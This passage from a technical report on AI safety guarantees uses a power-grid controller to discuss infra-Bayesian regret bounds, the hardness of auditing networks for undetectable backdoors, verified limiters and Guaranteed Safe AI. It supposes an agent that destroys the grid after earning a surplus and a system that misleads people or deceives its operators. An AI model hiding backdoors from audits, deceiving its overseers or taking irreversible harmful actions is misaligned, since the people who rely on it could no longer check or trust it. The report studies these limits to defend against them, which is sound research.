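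This does not protect against a catastrophe. The learner plans for the worst outcome in its region, but the region starts too small, so at first the learner underestimates what the adversary can do. Kosoy and Pathak call this "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The learner discovers a danger by experiencing it, and in this example it would repeat an unfamiliar action 10,000 times before drawing any conclusion. The regret bound also grows with the range of possible rewards, much as Christiano's low-stakes bound grows with the harm a single decision can do.

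*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles small problems in which actions have no lasting effects. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment with this kind of uncertainty.

The agent needs an unusual rule for updating on evidence, because new evidence can change which model is the worst case. Suppose the agent has two models of the grid and no probabilities for choosing between them. Both put the chance of a storm at 50%, and they predict these rewards:

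| | No storm | Storm, keep running | Storm, shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Before the season starts, a plan to keep running in a storm is worth 0.5 under both models. A plan to shut down is worth 0.7 under Model A but only 0.2 under Model B, so the plan to keep running has the better worst case. Once a storm arrives, an agent that looked only at the storm columns would switch to shutting down, because that guarantees 0.4 and continuing to run guarantees nothing.

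To keep its plans consistent, the infra-Bayesian agent carries forward the reward each model predicted for the branch that didn't happen. It values a plan under each model as

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

where *f* is the reward, μ is the model's probability distribution, λ is a weight and *b* is the amount carried forward. Here *b* is 0.5 for Model A and 0 for Model B, so the agent still prefers to keep running. Its guarantee of 0.5 therefore covers the season as a whole, with and without a storm. During the storm itself, the agent turns down a certain 0.4 for an action that earns nothing if Model A is right.

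### Criticism of the worst-case guarantee

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi (2023) examined what these theorems imply about real-world behaviour. He found the general guarantees "pretty weak", although better than those of classical theory.

The classical problem is that a learner can do well under all its hypotheses and still behave absurdly. Suppose every hypothesis treats each day's outcome as an independent draw, and the learner takes a needlessly harmful action for as long as good and bad days alternate perfectly. A long alternation is almost impossible under any of the hypotheses, so this behaviour adds almost nothing to the learner's regret under them. But if the days do alternate, the learner takes the harmful action forever.

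Partial hypotheses rule out some of these habits. In Matolcsi's example, the bad days fall on the square-free numbers, which are not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square. No simple model of a classical agent generates this sequence, but a simple partial hypothesis can require every fourth and every ninth day to be good and leave the other days unspecified. If a bad day adds 3 to the loss and the foolish action adds 1, an adversary bound by this hypothesis can normally cause an average loss of 2 a day by making all the other days bad. If a learner acts foolishly whenever it sees the square-free pattern, the adversary can produce that pattern and raise the average loss to 2.8, so a learner with low regret under this hypothesis can't have this habit.

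The guarantee weakens when things go unexpectedly well. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects everything it can't explain to be as bad as possible. The rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, which together outweigh a burn. The agent has now done better than the worst case it expected, so the guarantee doesn't stop it from touching the stove.

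The same thing can happen on the grid. An operator that earns 0.99 a day against a benchmark of 0.9 builds up a surplus of 0.09 a day. If we applied the same comparison to a grid that can collapse permanently, an agent with a ten-year run could destroy it after a little over nine years, earn nothing afterwards and still have no regret.

A commenter defending the theory replied that an agent touches the stove only to explore, just as early chemists ran experiments on substances that must have looked pointless to their neighbours. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already been burned many times, so exploration wasn't the issue. The commenter conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it unless some plausible hypothesis favoured it. The commenter then tried to state a stronger condition that would exclude this behaviour,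 but withdrew one version after noticing that two hypotheses can both be true but share no optimal policy. A tentative conclusion was that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses may have to keep touching the stove occasionally, because doing so could always have some undiscovered benefit.

Matolcsi also considered adding hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything unexplained, so that good luck would no longer be surprising. But any fixed period for the average can fail, because the environment can produce longer and longer runs of good and bad days. If the period is the agent's whole life, some hypotheses become impractical to test. For example, an agent might have to spend half its life touching stoves to find out whether they eventually turn things to gold.

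All these results exclude irreversible traps, which is a more basic limitation for this report's question. Matolcsi says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there might be traps. Infra-Bayesianism offers an alternative to complete models of the world, but it therefore does not yet provide a bound on catastrophe.

It is also unclear whether anyone can find a set of hypotheses that is both rich enough and fast enough to use. The commenter thought one probably exists, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can work across many fields. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results show how quickly the computation can become intractable, though they don't contradict the commenter's view.

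### Judging a finished model

Auditing a finished network can be hard even if the world is simple. Suppose the grid controller reads 100 on-off signals, and the auditor wants to know whether any of the roughly 10^30 combinations makes it open the wrong breaker. A network can compute any logical formula, so a program that answered this question for every network could also tell whether any given formula can be made true by some combination of inputs. Computer scientists believe that no efficient program can do that for all formulas. If so, no efficient audit can certify every safe model that an untrusted supplier might deliver. Undetectable backdoors lead to the same conclusion.

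This limit applies to auditing arbitrary models, and many actual models may be easier to audit. The methods that remove backdoors without finding them rely on the true answers having a simple structure, and estimates from a model's internals might one day give useful warnings. But neither approach yet provides a bound for a large language model.

UK AISI thinks that evidence from experiments on current models may be too weak, and that full formal verification may be too hard to achieve. It aims instead for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The guaranteed success rate is usually 1 − ε, so these guarantees have the same weakness as others with a tolerance. UK AISI intends to combine them with tests of behaviour and of model internals,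 and says it is still far from being able to build a safety case this way.

One of its researchers described an idea that might give a guarantee that holds more than just on average. It assumes that human judges are wrong on some unknown share ε of questions, rather than that their errors are unbiased. The debate protocol would then check whether errors on any such share could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. For example, it would withhold an answer that depended entirely on one rare question, because the judges might be wrong about that question. This would protect individual answers but lead to more refusals.

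### Proofs supplied with a system

A designer, unlike an auditor, can choose to build only systems whose safety has a short proof. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one takes time roughly proportional to its length. Similarly, anyone given the factors of RSA-2048 could check them with one multiplication.

Suppose breakers A and B must never be open at the same time. Testing can't establish this for a network with 10^30 possible inputs, but the designer can put a small program between the network and the breakers that blocks any command that would leave both open. If at least one breaker is closed at the start, at least one will always be closed, because a command that gets through leaves at least one closed and a blocked command changes nothing. This proof holds whatever the network does, even if it contains a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

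Proofs can also cover events that unfold over time. Let $x_t$ be how far a power line's temperature is above normal in hour *t*, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

where $u_t$ is heating from the electrical load and $w_t$ is heating from the weather. The line fails at 100 degrees above normal. A limiter keeps $u_t$ to at most 16, and $w_t$ never exceeds 2. If $x_t$ is at most 90, then $x_{t+1}$ is at most 72 + 16 + 2 = 90. A line that starts below 90 therefore stays at or below 90 forever, and checking this takes one line of arithmetic.

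When chance plays a part, the designer can supply a function *B* that measures how close the grid is to collapse. *B* must never be negative, must be at least 1 in any state of collapse, and must not rise by more than *c* on average per decision, whatever the controller does. Then

$$\Pr[\text{collapse within } T \text{ decisions}] \;\le\; B(x_0) + cT$$

If we follow the grid until it collapses or *T* decisions have passed, the expected value of *B* at that point is at most $B(x_0) + cT$. The probability of collapse is no higher than this expected value, because *B* is at least 1 in every collapse. With a starting value of 0.001, a *c* of 5 in a billion and a million decisions a year, the yearly chance of collapse is at most 0.6%. That meets the operator's 1% target without the 300 million clean trials that testing would need.

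### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a research strategy based on proofs of this kind. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the power line, the temperature equation and the limit on the weather are the world model, "$x_t$ stays below 100" is the specification, and the inequality is the proof.

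The most serious objection is that the proof covers only the model, not the world. Suppose a hotter summer makes $w_t$ as high as 5. A line at 90 then rises to 93 in the first hour and passes 100 in the fifth. The line fails even though the proof is still correct about the original model. The operator could have allowed for a $w_t$ of up to 5 by limiting $u_t$ to 13 instead of 16, so a more cautious model means less capacity.

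This requirement resembles realizability, but the model can be incomplete as long as it includes limits that the real grid never exceeds. Infra-Bayesianism uses this kind of partial description. The proof above doesn't need a probability distribution for the weather, but it does need a highest possible value, which somebody has to justify with real-world evidence. Unlike the learner in Kosoy and Pathak's work, engineers don't have to discover the limit by exceeding it, because they can set it generously before the system operates.

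Scale is another difficulty. *Safety cases at AISI* notes that advocates of stronger verification consider it necessary for sufficient safety, but that most frontier developers don't use it and it may not scale to frontier models. Designers can partly avoid this problem by verifying a small limiter around a large network, as in the examples. This works if a simple rule can separate safe actions from dangerous ones, but nobody has such a rule for a system that writes software or scientific papers.

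Much of the progress in 2025 and 2026 was in mathematics that could support such proofs. Appel and Kosoy extended regret bounds to partial hypotheses, and Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a computer can handle efficiently. Bengio and colleagues pursue a similar goal with a guardrail that uses an estimated bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof. None of this work verifies a frontier model.

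### What the specification has to cover

A proof protects only against the harms that the specification names. The program that keeps A and B from being open together does nothing about breakers C and D, and an attacker who has read the specification knows to use those. The designer could instead specify an outcome, such as "no more than 1,000 homes lose power at once". This covers every way of causing a large blackout, including ways nobody has thought of, but the proof still won't protect against any that the world model leaves out.

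The specification must also use terms that can be defined in the model, which is easy for temperature but not for deception. *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* argues that whether an action deceives someone depends on the AI system together with its environment, so a checker would have to predict consequences in a world that may be too complex for it. Properties of the system alone are more feasible to check, such as whether it contains a particular mechanism or the goal of an internal search process.

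A commenter objected that what matters is whether the system tries to deceive people, which researchers could study in much simpler environments. The post's author agreed that such studies would provide some evidence, but thought the answer would depend on how many opportunities for deception the real environment offers. A system explaining why a protein recipe is safe has more ways to mislead people than one that might insert a backdoor into code.

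If the specification concerns only the system's internals, somebody also has to show that meeting it prevents harm. Even if the grid controller were proved to contain no mechanism for deceiving its operators, it could still misjudge the load and cause a collapse.

Finally, the specification has to leave the system useful. A controller that never changes a breaker satisfies the rule about A and B, but it can't run the grid. The designer needs to state what the system must do as well as what it must avoid, and some of those requirements will conflict. If the only way to prevent a blackout at a hospital is to open both breakers, the small program will block the command.
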